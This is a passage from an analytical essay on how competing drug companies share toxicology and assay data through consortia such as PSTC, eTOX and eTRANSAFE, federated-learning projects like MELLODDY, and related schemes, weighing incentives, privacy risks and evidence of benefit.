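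Evidence about the effect on drug development is weaker. C-Path says that the kidney markers have made it easier to detect and monitor injury, and cites speakers from AstraZeneca and Merck at its own anniversary workshop. The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI) also obtained FDA and EMA qualifications for kidney markers, in 2010, and its article *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)* describes the markers as routine throughout the drug industry. Both organisations are describing their own achievements. The pesticide paper found that toxicologists do not consistently measure urinary markers, but pesticide studies have different data requirements. It's quite possible that drug companies adopted the tests while pesticide makers, who had no part in the effort, mostly did not.

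### Why the contributor's dilemma was weaker

In the earlier example of thirteen firms, a firm did better by withholding its study whatever the others did. Suppose now that the firms want a regulator to accept a marker. Acceptance is worth 12 units to each firm, and contributing still uses up 4. If the regulator will accept the marker only with every firm's data, a firm that withholds saves 4 but loses 12, so it should contribute as long as it expects the others to.

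The incentive to share disappears if the regulator would be satisfied without that firm's data, because the firm could then withhold its data and keep the full 12. Companies outside the consortium are in the same position, since any drug developer may use a qualified marker. Regulators rarely say how much evidence is enough, and that uncertainty probably encourages sharing, because no member can be sure that the others' data will be enough.

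Members had other reasons to take part. They could argue for their own markers, influence which uses the consortium asked for, and learn how to run the other markers before outsiders did. At a 2010 workshop, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Workshop Summary*, Woosley said he thought companies were willing to share mainly because drugs take so long to develop.

### Patents, secrecy and competition law

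The companies had to decide who would own any invention that came out of their joint work on a test. Under PSTC's terms, a member may patent a method that comes out of the collaboration but must give the other members access to it, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. Members of SEMATECH, a consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987, similarly had to share patented innovations with each other royalty-free.

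The rule prevents a member from using the others' data to validate a test and then charging them whatever it likes for it, or refusing to let them use it. It doesn't protect outsiders in the same way, so a regulator could qualify a test that non-members would still need a licence to run.

C-Path has since opened some of the data to outsiders. Its *Biomarker Data Repository (BmDR) Technical Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) sets out the terms of a repository that C-Path piloted in 2019 and formally launched in 2023, with money from the FDA and PSTC. The repository starts with kidney markers and holds results from animals and people.

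Contributors mask their data before sending them and keep ownership. Any researcher can apply with a research plan, and C-Path decides whether to approve it. An approved researcher pays nothing, may use the data only for that plan and must write up the results in publishable form. Some contributors don't let outsiders request their data, and for those data C-Path publishes only summaries of its own analyses.

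Contributors can also end their agreement on sixty days' notice, and C-Path must then delete their data. This makes it easier for a cautious legal department to agree, but if a large contributor left, nobody could use the repository to repeat analyses that relied on its data. Under IMI's stricter rules for eTOX, a company that left early still had to give the other participants access.

The FDA's involvement didn't exempt the companies from competition law. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, found no American statute, regulation or court decision that exempts work because it is precompetitive. Companies that publicly register a joint research project can avoid some penalties, including triple damages, but a court can still find that the project harmed competition. PSTC is probably among the safer pools, since its members compare laboratory tests and don't need to discuss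 which drugs they are developing. A pool in which members learn which targets their rivals have abandoned would be harder to defend.

Another objection is that the FDA could be reluctant to reject work it helped to shape, since it helped to found C-Path and advises PSTC on its evidence before judging that evidence. C-Path also takes fees from the companies. But without early advice, companies could waste animals and money on the wrong studies. It is some reassurance that European and Japanese regulators also reviewed the first seven markers. Most of the consortium's 23 candidates did not reach a submission, which suggests that it did not submit them indiscriminately.

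### Impurities that many companies share

The eTOX analysis of safe limits covered impurities that do not damage DNA. Impurities that damage DNA can cause cancer, so an international guideline, ICH M7, sets much lower limits for them. A company has to work out which chemicals left over from making its drug might be mutagenic, meaning they change DNA.

The usual laboratory check is the Ames test. It uses bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them growing unless they get a particular nutrient. The laboratory exposes them to the chemical and gives them very little of that nutrient. If the chemical causes mutations, some will repair the defect by chance, and more colonies than usual will grow.

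A company gives up little by sharing the result. Chemists at many companies buy the same reagents from the same catalogues, and a rival who learns that one of them is mutagenic learns nothing about the disease or target the company is working on. Repeating the test is a much bigger burden, because a company may first have to make and purify enough of the impurity, then pay a laboratory and wait weeks for the answer, all while trying to keep its drug on schedule. If ten companies use the same reagent and one shares its test result, the other nine can avoid that work.

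Some impurities are more commercially sensitive. The chemicals made in the last steps of a synthesis often closely resemble the finished drug, so a rival could guess the drug from them. Test results for these chemicals need the same protection as results for any other secret structure.

Lhasa won its job in eTOX partly because of its experience with exchanges of mutagenicity results. According to Briggs and colleagues, it had also handled results from repeated-dose studies on excipients, the ingredients of a medicine other than the drug itself, such as fillers and solvents.

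Whether competitors can safely share a fact depends on what else is in the record. For example, eTRANSAFE's list of things to remove from a drug study included the excipient used as a carrier, but a study of a solvent on its own doesn't reveal which drug the study's owner meant to dissolve in it.

A contribution rule would also be easier to write for these exchanges than for BioCelerate, whose members could apparently meet their minimum with a compound nobody else cared about. The rule could count a result only if the chemical is not yet in the database and at least one other member uses it.

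### Nitrosamines and the effect of a deadline

In 2018 regulators found that valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained a nitrosamine, one of a family of chemicals that includes strong carcinogens. Recalls followed, and regulators told companies to check their other medicines. Companies had until the end of March 2021 to assess the risk in chemically made drugs. The FDA then set an October 2023 deadline for confirming the results and making any changes, and later moved it to August 2025 for nitrosamines that form from the drug itself.

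Nitrosamines can form when traces of nitrite in an excipient react with the drug. A company therefore needs to know how much nitrite its excipients contain, and other companies buying from the same suppliers need the same numbers. Lhasa hosts a shared database of these measurements, which are among the least commercially sensitive data a drug company holds.

Data on a particular nitrosamine's toxicity are more valuable. Without them, regulators apply a very low default limit, so a reassuring result may determine whether a medicine stays on sale. The structure is seldom secret, because the medicine is already on the market, but a company may still be reluctant to share its data. If several firms make the same drug, the one with the reassuring result could keep selling it while its competitors recall theirs. A company that discloses an alarming result could face lawsuits.

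A deadline should make companies more willing to share, since they all need the answer at the same time and it loses much of its value afterwards. But it could also discourage sharing, because a company with eighteen months left will run its own test if lawyers take a year to clear each result. So a deadline is most likely to lead to sharing when a broker and signed agreements are already in place, as they were at Lhasa in 2018.

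### A small release to everyone

In 2022 Boehringer Ingelheim, Roche, Johnson & Johnson and Merck KGaA shared data with the public instead of only with each other. They released previously unpublished results from 153 tests on 19 drug substances, as European Pharmaceutical Review's *Big Pharma shares substance data to decrease animal testing* reported. Anyone can download the files free from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), in the format that chemical companies use to report to it.

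This material differed from most of eTOX. The tests covered the substances' physical and chemical properties and environmental effects as well as their toxicity, so 153 is not the number of animal studies. The stated purpose was to improve computer predictions and read-across, which both require users to know the structures.

The four companies presented the release as a trial run for a programme that any company could join. The release shows that companies will publish some results without getting access to rivals' data in return. But the companies chose the substances themselves, and the 19 they chose equal about 1% of the number of compounds in eTOX. It's hard to see what would make a company release its more sensitive results this way, because no regulator is waiting for the data and there are no other members to notice who has given little.

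### When the law makes companies share

Makers of industrial chemicals have less choice about sharing data. *The benefits and challenges of opening toxicology control data* (Currie and Dodds, 2017) explains that both EU and American law require organisations that want to make or import the same substance to share data, to avoid unnecessary animal studies. The newcomer usually compensates the data's owner.

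Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company that needs an animal test for its registration must first find out whether someone has already done it. If so, it has to ask for the existing study instead of running another. The two sides must try to agree on how to divide the cost fairly.

In a hypothetical example, a company has spent €300,000 on a study of a solvent. A second company wants to register the same solvent and pays the first company half, €150,000. A third company then pays €100,000, which the first two split equally. Each company has spent €100,000 to meet the legal requirement, and the laboratory has dosed one set of animals instead of three.

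Compulsory sharing solves two problems that voluntary pools struggle with. An owner can't refuse just to keep a competitor out of the market, and companies can't free-ride because each pays for the data it uses. Payment also compensates owners for the loss that discouraged sharing in the earlier example of the contributor's dilemma.

The newcomer, though, usually buys only permission to rely on the study for its own registration. Currie and Dodds, who worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta and the Open Data Institute, write that the compensation schemes restrict other uses. A company with a similar chemical has no right to use the study for read-across. A university that wanted to train a model on 500 full reports would have to negotiate with the companies that own them, which wrote their licences individually and for other purposes. ECHA publishes summaries of many registered studies, but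 these rarely include the detail on individual animals that eTRANSAFE set out to collect.

Payment can even make owners less willing to publish, because a study that earns money each time another company registers the substance is income they would lose by giving it away. Currie and Dodds expected this problem with data on untreated control animals too. Those data contain nothing secret, but contract laboratories might see them as a source of income.

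The same law would need changes to work for drug companies' archives. Two makers of a solvent both know its structure, so sharing a study reveals little about either business. An experimental drug normally has only one owner, so a duty to share data on the same substance would rarely apply before generic versions appeared. To cover the abandoned compounds in eTOX, the law would have to include *similar* substances, and a company would then have to disclose its structures before anyone could tell whether the duty applied.

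## MELLODDY and its successors: sharing trained models instead of data

In the pools described so far, companies sent their records to somebody else, even if only to a broker that kept them hidden. In June 2019 ten drug companies began a three-year project, MELLODDY, to see whether they could learn from each other's data without sending any. They used federated learning, in which participants jointly train a model while each keeps its data on computers it controls. Bayer, Janssen, Novartis and Servier took part, as they had in eTOX.

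IMI again paid part of the cost. Johnson & Johnson's *New research consortium seeks to accelerate drug discovery using machine learning* put the budget at €18.4 million for 17 partners. According to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, the drug companies provided €10 million of this. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported that members could use any predictions the project produced while it was still running.

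### Laboratory tests, not animal studies

MELLODDY's data came from assays, which are laboratory tests on cells or purified proteins. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe the main kind, in which a laboratory tests a compound at several concentrations to find the one that produces half the full effect. Some assays measure a compound's effect on a disease target. Others help predict how the body will absorb or break it down, or check whether it acts on proteins it should not affect. An assay can show that a compound blocks a channel in heart cells, but it can't show what a month of dosing does to a dog's liver.

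More than 40,000 main assays supplied about 100 million measurements on about 20 million compounds. The companies also used roughly 2 billion measurements from quick single-concentration screening tests to train the models, but not to score them. The project covered about 10,000 times as many compounds as eTOX, but most of its compounds had been through only a few assays, whereas an eTOX study reports on many organs.

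According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, all ten companies contributed most of their accumulated discovery data to MELLODDY. In eTOX, the companies had shared only about half of the studies they first counted. One reason for the difference must be that no rival would ever read the MELLODDY data. Another is that assay results were already in searchable databases, so nobody had to extract them from scanned reports.

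Each company prepared its own data with the same software, which turned every chemical structure into a fingerprint, a long row of ones and zeros that records which small fragments the molecule contains. The software then removed the structures and the names and targets of the assays, leaving each assay as a numbered column. The partners in eTOX had considered masking structures in a similar way so that they could send the masked data to model builders, but in MELLODDY each company kept even the fingerprints to itself.

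### One round of training

The model was a neural network in two parts. All ten companies trained the first part, the trunk, which turns a fingerprint into a shorter list of numbers describing the compound. Each company also had its own private second part, the head, which turns those numbers into predictions for that company's assays. The companies therefore didn't have to agree on which of their tests measured the same thing, a problem that had taken up much of eTOX's time. If greasy molecules do badly in assays at several companies, the trunk can learn to detect greasiness from all of them at once, and each head learns how greasiness affects the results of its own company's tests.

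Training repeats the following steps many times:

1. Each company runs a batch of its compounds through the trunk and its own head, and compares the predictions with the results it measured.
2. From the errors it calculates gradients, which show how the total error would change if each number in the network rose slightly. It adjusts its head straight away and tells nobody.
3. It disguises its gradients for the trunk by adding random numbers called masks, and sends them to a central server.
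4. The server adds up what it receives from all the companies and returns the total.
5. Each company removes the last mask and makes the same change to its copy of the trunk.

In its simplest form, the change is

W_new = W_old − η × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₁₀g₁₀)

where W is one of the trunk's numbers, g is each company's gradient for it, w is that company's share of the influence and η is a small step size. By default, every data point counted equally, so companies with more data had more influence. The partners also tried giving companies more equal influence, but the default worked better.

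Suppose three companies, with 100, 300 and 600 measurements, are training a trunk that contains a single number, currently 0.50. The step size is 0.1.

| Company | Share | Gradient | Share × gradient | Masks agreed in pairs | Mask common to all | Company sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +5, +2 | +10 | 17.2 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −5, +7 | +10 | 11.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2, −7 | +10 | 1.3 |
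| Total | 1.0 | | 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 30.2 |

The paired masks cancel out because one company in each pair adds what the other subtracts. The server doesn't have the common mask, so it can't compute the individual gradients or their true total. The companies subtract 30 from 30.2 and get 0.2. The trunk's number becomes 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48.

This is called secure aggregation. Company A can subtract its own 0.2 and work out that B's and C's gradients sum to zero, but it can't tell that one was positive and the other negative. With only two companies, each could use the same subtraction to get the other's exact gradient.

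All this took a lot of work, and computing cost about $1.19 million in the third year. Each company kept its own systems closed to the others, so engineers had to help fix faults they could not see, and one company's mistake could mean extra work for all ten. After an outside firm audited the security, at least three drug companies had to review any change to the code.

### How much the joint models gained

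For comparison, each company also trained a model on its own data alone. It then tested both models on about a fifth of its data, which it had kept out of training.

For a fair test, the training data must not contain compounds closely related to the test compounds. A company can check this for its own compounds, but comparing them with a rival's would reveal which areas of chemistry they share. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies considered even this sensitive. Each company therefore applied the same sorting rule to its own structures, so that similar compounds at different companies would mostly be put in the same group without anyone comparing them.

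Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint models were typically 4% better at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% better at estimating how active a compound is. These percentages are easy to misread, because they are shares of the *gap* between a company's own model and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review that calls the improvements modest, gives the range of scores that the companies' own models achieved. Taking the middle of each range:

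| Score (1 is perfect) | Company's own model | Share of gap closed | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR, for sorting compounds | 0.70 | 4% | 0.712 |
| R², for estimating values | 0.35 | 2% | 0.363 |

AUC-PR is higher when a model finds more of the active compounds with fewer false alarms. R² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the predictions account for. A typical company's score rose by about 0.01 on either measure after it gained access to perhaps ten times as much data as it held.

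Some companies did better, with the largest average gains reaching 12.5% in AUC-PR and 4.8% in R², according to *Paper comment*, a 2023 blog post by someone who had worked under the project's leader, Hugo Ceulemans. The post is friendly to the project but critical of some of its measurements. The project anonymised its results, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies that gained most had brought a lot of data or very little.

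The kind of assay also mattered. In *MELLODDY*, the main paper on the results, Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues found markedly larger gains for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug) and for the panels of tests that companies use to check for unwanted effects. This makes sense because most drug companies run these tests on most kinds of compound, whereas if only one company works on a disease target, the other nine may have no relevant data. The researchers also found that adding data kept improving the models, but by less and less.

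Even for pharmacokinetics, the gain was small at first. MELLODDY's slide deck *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery* reports an average improvement of 1.63% in AUC-PR in the second year, with a standard deviation of 0.013. If both figures were calculated from the ten companies' individual gains, the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average, and some companies probably gained almost nothing that year.

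The joint models could also make confident predictions for more compounds. Oldenhof and colleagues give the increase as 10%, the cancer review as 12% and the blog post *Paper comment* as 5.5%. These sources may be measuring the increase differently. For example, if a company's own model made confident predictions for half of its compounds, a rise of 5.5 percentage points would cover 11% of the remaining compounds. *Paper comment* argues that 5.5% of a million compounds is still 55,000, but adds that most of the new confident predictions were that a compound would be inactive.

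A small average gain could still be worth having, because a model costs almost nothing to run and chemists may consult it about thousands of molecules. But we lack evidence that the models led chemists to choose better molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues write that all ten companies saw benefits and aimed to use the models in their own projects, but that doesn't show the companies went on to use them. The companies also scored the models themselves on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the test, though they can check the method because the partners published much of the code.

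### What a trained model can reveal

A model keeps traces of the data it learned from. The MELLODDY partners worried most about an attack called membership inference. A rival who suspects that another company is working on a particular molecule tests whether the model, or an update to it, shows signs of training on that molecule. The rival has to guess the structure first, but confirming a correct guess could reveal part of the other company's strategy.

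Pejó and colleagues tested this attack for the project. Oldenhof and colleagues report that, with the update from a single company, they could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a compound was in that company's data. In practice, a rival checking many molecules could still get mostly false alarms. If the rival checked 1,000 molecules, ten of which were in the data, and the attack was right 90% of the time both for molecules in the data and for those outside it, it would correctly flag nine of the ten but also flag 99 of the other 990. Only about one in twelve flagged molecules would be in the data. That share would be much higher if the rival started with a short list of good guesses.

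Secure aggregation is the main defence, because nobody sees a single company's update. A member can still attack the combined update and may learn that some company used a compound, but not which one. This protection is weaker if everyone knows that only one other member works on that kind of drug.

The protection also fails if membership changes. When a company leaves, its rivals can compare the totals from before and after, and attribute any difference to that company. All ten companies therefore had to take part in every round. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups.

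Differential privacy is a stronger defence, which adds enough random noise to set a provable limit on what anyone can learn about a single record. The partners rejected it because it made the predictions too inaccurate. The typical gain is only 0.01, so even a small loss of accuracy could cancel it out.

In its risk analysis, the consortium assumed that members would follow the rules but try to learn what they could about their rivals. It reasoned that a company that sent false updates would damage its own model more than anyone else's. That argument holds for a company that wants a good model, but it offers little protection against one that cares more about its rivals' secrets. The consortium relied on audits and contracts to guard against that kind of company.

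Publishing a finished model carries a similar risk. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) found that an attacker can identify some training molecules from a model's predictions alone. The attacker needs data similar to the training data, which a rival drug company is more likely to have than most outsiders. Models that represent molecules as graphs of atoms joined by bonds leaked the least.

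Masking also hides how useful each company's contribution was. The standard way to divide credit fairly, the Shapley value, requires comparing models for every possible combination of members. Ten companies form about 1,000 combinations. At MELLODDY's fastest rate of about 34 hours per model, training a model for each combination, one after another, would take nearly four years.

The private heads discouraged the simplest kind of free-riding, since a company that brings no assay data has nothing to train a head on and gets no predictions. But a company could in principle include only a few assays in the joint training, keep the finished trunk, and later train a new head on the data it had held back.

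### Effiris: learning from labels on public compounds

Lhasa, the honest broker in eTOX, developed a simpler method called Effiris. It covers secondary pharmacology, meaning a drug's effects on proteins other than its target, such as hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block hERG can disturb the heart's rhythm.

In *From Private Data to Shared Knowledge* (2023), Hanser, Johnston and colleagues describe the method in terms of teachers and a student. Each company trains a "teacher" model on its private data and never releases it. The company then uses the teacher to label a set of public compounds, for example by predicting whether each one blocks hERG, and sends the labels to Lhasa. Lhasa trains a new "student" model on the labels from all the companies, and everybody can use it.

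I think this would be easier to explain to a legal department than MELLODDY. A company sends one file of predictions about publicly known molecules, and its lawyers can read the file first. A rival also can't query the teacher model about a molecule of its choice, which membership inference usually requires. But the company has to trust Lhasa, which receives each company's labels separately.

The student can learn only from the company models' predictions for the public compounds. If a company has tested hundreds of molecules from a chemical family that is missing from the public set, most of what it knows about that family never reaches Lhasa. The companies also have to agree that their tests measure the same effect, which MELLODDY's separate heads made unnecessary.

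Lhasa Limited's *Anticipating and mitigating adverse drug reactions through machine learning* (2023) claims that the student beat every individual teacher at predicting hERG results on a public test set. This is encouraging, but companies care more about results on their own compounds, which may be quite different from public ones. Roche made that comparison after joining other companies in a trial of Effiris. According to *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, Effiris covered a wider range of chemistry than Roche's in-house models, though the choice of public compounds limited its coverage. Roche took part in the trial but did not develop the method, so this is the closest thing to an independent test.

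Seven companies contributed to the trial, which covered nine effects and which Lhasa Limited called a hackathon. Lhasa asked them for label files and offered authorship and access to Effiris in return. A separate consortium paid for continued development. An undated Lhasa page, *How to better anticipate and mitigate adverse drug reactions*, lists only Takeda, GSK and UCB as its members. *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* (Sabnis and Delaunois, March 2025) announced that *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published the underlying method, which Lhasa developed with eight of its members.

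The eTRANSAFE partners built modelling software called Flame for a related purpose. Sanz and colleagues describe how it can export a model without any information about the compounds it was trained on, and can combine several models into one. Companies could each build a model on studies they weren't allowed to share and then pool the models. But removing the compound information doesn't stop membership inference, which uses only the model's behaviour.

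### Apheris and its networks

MELLODDY's partners planned to turn their platform into a paid service and expected to start in 2023, but they do not appear to have launched one under that name. Apheris, a Berlin company, now runs several federated networks for drug companies, and a scientist who led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY has since written for Apheris.

The network's basic rule, according to Tech.eu's *Berlin’s Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026), is that members let it train on their data, keep ownership of that data, and get better models in return. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) counts nine large drug companies in the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, the biggest of the networks whose membership it gives.

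| Project | What the models predict | Members | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISB, first model | How a drug molecule fits into a protein | Five companies in one training run | Trained |
| AISB Bind | How tightly a molecule binds | AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson | Training due to start in September, models due in early 2027 |
| ADMET Network | Absorption, breakdown and toxicity | Five in the reported results | Trained, with updates as new data arrive |
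| Antibody Developability Consortium | Whether a company can manufacture an antibody drug | AbbVie, argenx, Lundbeck, Takeda | First data due in early 2027 |

The ADMET Network is the closest to MELLODDY. It also has a shared trunk, but starts it from a model already trained on public data. Apheris' *ADMET Network* reports that all five members gained at the median and that the network closed up to 25% of a gap. That figure isn't directly comparable with MELLODDY's 4%, because 25% is the best result and 4% was typical. MELLODDY's figure also averaged over thousands of disease targets, where there was less to learn from other companies. The fairest comparison would be with MELLODDY's own pharmacokinetic assays.

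Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* reports that the structure model's share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52% after training on more than 20,000 private structures. It also claims that the model beat any that a single member could train alone. However, Apheris sells the service, and no outside group appears to have checked either result.

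The former AstraZeneca scientist argues in Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix* that a member's contribution should be measured by whether its data fill gaps in the other members' data, not by the number of compounds. MELLODDY's diminishing returns support this. But the idea is hard to turn into a membership rule, because nobody can see where the gaps are without comparing the companies' chemical structures.

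The antibody consortium avoids some of this by producing new data. Members contribute the sequences of their antibodies, and any spare places are filled from public sources. Ginkgo Datapoints, a laboratory company, then makes and tests 10,000 antibodies by the same methods, so the results should be easier to compare than data from old archives. But Ginkgo presumably needs the sequences to make the antibodies, so members have to trust it with information they hide from each other.

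### TuneLab: one large contributor and many small ones

In September 2025 the American drug company Eli Lilly gave small biotech firms access to some of its models through its TuneLab programme. Lilly had trained the models on data from hundreds of thousands of molecules, including safety data. The data cost Lilly over $1 billion to produce, according to Benchling (2026). Benchling, Revvity and Collaborative Drug Discovery (2026), which sell software to laboratories, have agreed to offer the models in their products.

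Revvity says that users, in exchange for access to the models, contribute data that improve them through federated learning. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes the same exchange, in which users let Lilly train on their data. None of the three software firms' announcements states a minimum contribution. Lilly may not need one at first, since its own data make up most of the pool and it loses little if a small firm contributes little.

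TuneLab also didn't need several members to join at once, because a biotech that joins gets models built on decades of Lilly's data even if nobody else has joined. The disadvantage is that TuneLab depends on Lilly, which sets the terms and also develops drugs, so a biotech might reasonably worry about helping a much larger competitor.

One addition comes closer to animal studies than anything in MELLODDY. insitro, an AI company that works with Lilly, has used Lilly's measurements from several species to build models that predict how much of a drug reaches a living animal's blood and how long it stays there, but not what it damages. insitro says these models compare favourably with the usual method, extrapolating from laboratory tests. As with Apheris, there do not appear to be any independent results for TuneLab.

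### What nobody can look up

Suppose a federated model predicts an 80% chance that a new compound will damage the liver. A toxicologist would want to know which compounds and doses the prediction is based on, and whether the damage healed when dosing stopped. In eTOX, she could open the old studies and decide whether they were relevant. With a federated model, she sees only the prediction, because the studies stay with companies she can't identify.

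This may not matter much for an assay. If a model predicts that a compound will block hERG, a laboratory can test the prediction fairly quickly. Checking a prediction about a month of dosing takes a month and another group of animals, so the evidence behind it matters more. That is one reason to be careful about extending MELLODDY's results to toxicity in animals. Another is that the companies had assay results for millions of compounds, but eTOX had animal studies for fewer than 2,000.

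A model can also predict only the outcomes its builders chose. When the eTOX companies donated their studies, nobody had planned for the chemists' later search for a pattern of blood changes. With a federated model, that search would have required someone to define the pattern as a task beforehand and every company to label its data for it.

Errors are also harder to find. BioCelerate and the FDA could match different names for the same lung change because they had the records. If a company in a federated project labels its data inconsistently, the others see only a slightly worse model, and the masks prevent them from tracing the problem to that company.

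A pool could try to combine the two approaches by using a model to flag a risk and then letting users ask the data's owner for the study behind it. eTRANSAFE's partial sharing allowed something similar, since a toxicologist could follow up an anonymous record with its owner. Effiris might allow it too, because Lhasa knows which company sent which labels. In MELLODDY, users wouldn't know which company to ask, because secure aggregation is designed to stop anyone from working out whose data shaped the prediction.

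## What made rivals contribute, and what they held back

Six pools have left enough of a public record to compare. They differ in most of the terms that might explain why companies contributed.

| | eTOX | eTRANSAFE | VICT3R | BioCelerate | PSTC | MELLODDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 13 | 23 industry partners | 6 at launch, 7 in 2021 | Fewer at launch, later 16 | 10 |
| Shared | Results by dose group | Results for each animal | Results for untreated animals | Results for each animal | Test methods and results | Masked updates to a joint model |
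| Withheld | A quarter of the structures; private studies | Most donated data at the midpoint | Everything about dosed animals | Structures, unless the owner adds them | Identity of some test compounds | All the data |
| Who holds it | Lhasa | Lhasa | Pompeu Fabra University | BioCelerate, on Accenture technology | C-Path | Each company |
| Who pays | EU and companies | EU and companies | EU and companies | Members | Members, at least in part | EU and companies |
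| Entry rule | Join the project | Join the project | Join and sign a data agreement | Join TransCelerate; in 2018, give one compound a year | Join the consortium | Join the project and every training round |
| Outsiders' access | Small sample, paid licences, requests to owners | Subscription to a successor with part of the data | Partners only | Four studies | Accepted markers; some data in a later repository | Some of the software |
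| Regulator's role | No decision sought | FDA requires the data format | EMA is judging the method | FDA requires the format and helps improve it | FDA and EMA accepted seven markers | No decision sought |

### Control animals and dosed animals

Sanz and colleagues attribute the sharing to low rivalry. They write that safety is not "the main playground" for competition between drug companies, so joint projects are more feasible there. eTRANSAFE is a good test of this, because a toxicity study normally includes both dosed and untreated animals. The owner, broker, format and funding are the same for both groups, and the main difference is how much a competitor could learn from the results. The companies agreed that they could share results from untreated animals without restriction, but at the project's midpoint they could not share 91% of the data they had donated.

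Low rivalry therefore explains a lot about why companies shared data, but it applies only to some parts of a record, not to safety research as a whole. A competitor that learns of damage in a dosed rat, for example, can use that finding to avoid the drug's target.

TransCelerate's history also suggests that companies were more willing to cooperate on clinical trials than to share toxicity data. It began in 2012 with ten companies and five projects on clinical trials, and had 18 companies by August 2013, according to BioCentury. Its chief executive, Dalvir Gill, said it had started with trials because companies seemed most willing to cooperate there. When it offered a similar member-funded arrangement for animal toxicity data, called BioCelerate, six of its 19 companies joined, and five years later the pool had seven. Some companies may have stayed out because they saw no need for a second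 pool. Pfizer and Janssen, for example, were in eTOX and joined BioCelerate only in 2019.

Rivals also gain unequally from sharing. Mike Graziano, who led BioCelerate's toxicology project, gave Alsumidaie the example of a company in phase I that looks at the animal data of a competitor already in phase III. The company in phase I can use the data to decide whether to speed up, stop or redesign its molecule. The competitor probably gains less because it has already made most of those decisions. This may be why BioCelerate's founders agreed most easily to share data on drugs already on the market, where the company that is ahead has less to lose.

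Briggs and colleagues report that some eTOX companies considered data on marketed drugs the most sensitive they had. BioCelerate's six founders could start with a category of data that they all considered safe to share. The thirteen companies in eTOX let each owner classify its own records, which accommodated their disagreement but slowed the project.

### What a trusted host could not do

eTRANSAFE kept eTOX's broker and its four classes of access, and most of the donated data still could not go to the other members. A broker protects a record from people who have no permission to see it. But a competitor that reads a study with full permission can also use it against the owner, and no host can remove that risk.

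Other factors probably explain part of the difference between the two projects. SEND was still fairly new, so many of the studies companies held in that format were probably recent, and a recent compound is more likely to have related compounds still in development. Records of individual animals also reveal more than group averages do.

The difference is also smaller than it looks. The eTOX companies had expected to share about 20% of their archives fully, and the closest figure for eTRANSAFE, at its midpoint, is 9% of the donated data.

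Having Lhasa as the host may have helped persuade companies to deposit the studies at all. They donated studies faster than in eTOX, including many that no other member could read. BioCelerate has no known host like Lhasa, and its first agreement left out chemical structures. MELLODDY didn't need a host because each company kept its own data. A neutral host seems to be one way to handle the most sensitive fields, and pools without one have had to leave those fields out or have each company keep its own.

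Barrett (2020), in *Perspective on Data‐Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development*, is more sceptical. He writes mainly about data from human trials, which Johnson & Johnson and Bristol-Myers Squibb shared through brokers at Yale and Duke. He notes that even with those brokers, companies shared only low-risk data on approved drugs. He also lists unanswered questions about cost and liability and points out that a broker becomes a target for hackers and malicious insiders.

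### Public money and a common format

BioCelerate formed without a grant from IMI, so companies don't always need a public subsidy to start a pool. But it had the help of TransCelerate's existing policies and governance system, while the eTOX partners had to work out much of this for themselves.

IMI's grants went to universities and small firms, so they couldn't directly compensate drug companies for the risk of disclosing data. But IMI brought the companies together, and eTRANSAFE's pool restarted at about a tenth of its earlier size after the funding ended. This suggests the public projects helped make the pool larger and keep it going, even if companies could have started one without them.

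A common format such as SEND makes studies easier to prepare and send, although companies fill it in differently. It has little effect on what a rival could do with a study. eTOX collected thousands of studies without a common format, and companies in eTRANSAFE deposited studies in SEND format that they could not then release.

### The reward from a regulator

PSTC's members had the clearest reason to contribute, because they needed regulators to accept the same tests. About a hundred studies were enough to obtain several regulatory decisions. VICT3R's partners also want a regulator's approval. The other four pools formed without seeking approval, so it isn't a necessary incentive, but members with that goal know which data to collect and when they have succeeded.

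It is hard to tell whether companies shared because of this reward or because the data revealed little to rivals. PSTC could test its markers without knowing the structures of the compounds, and VICT3R's records come from animals that never received a drug. Industrial chemicals don't help answer the question, because the law compels their makers to share. A better test would involve data that are both sensitive and urgently needed. Toxicity results on particular nitrosamines come close, and counting how many companies shared those results and how many withheld them would help.

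### Trust built over years

Participants often say that trust led rivals to contribute data. *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment* claims that when one company releases data, others often follow, but it gives no figures. Its first author, Mark Cronin, belonged to the eTRANSAFE consortium.

The eTOX totals offer some support. According to Cases and colleagues, the database had 515 compounds with hidden structures in August 2014. It had about 490 when the project ended, although it had gained more than 500 compounds in between. Unless companies withdrew some compounds, they must have disclosed some structures they had previously hidden. Growing trust could explain this, but so could the passage of more than two years, because a structure becomes less sensitive as its owner loses interest in it.

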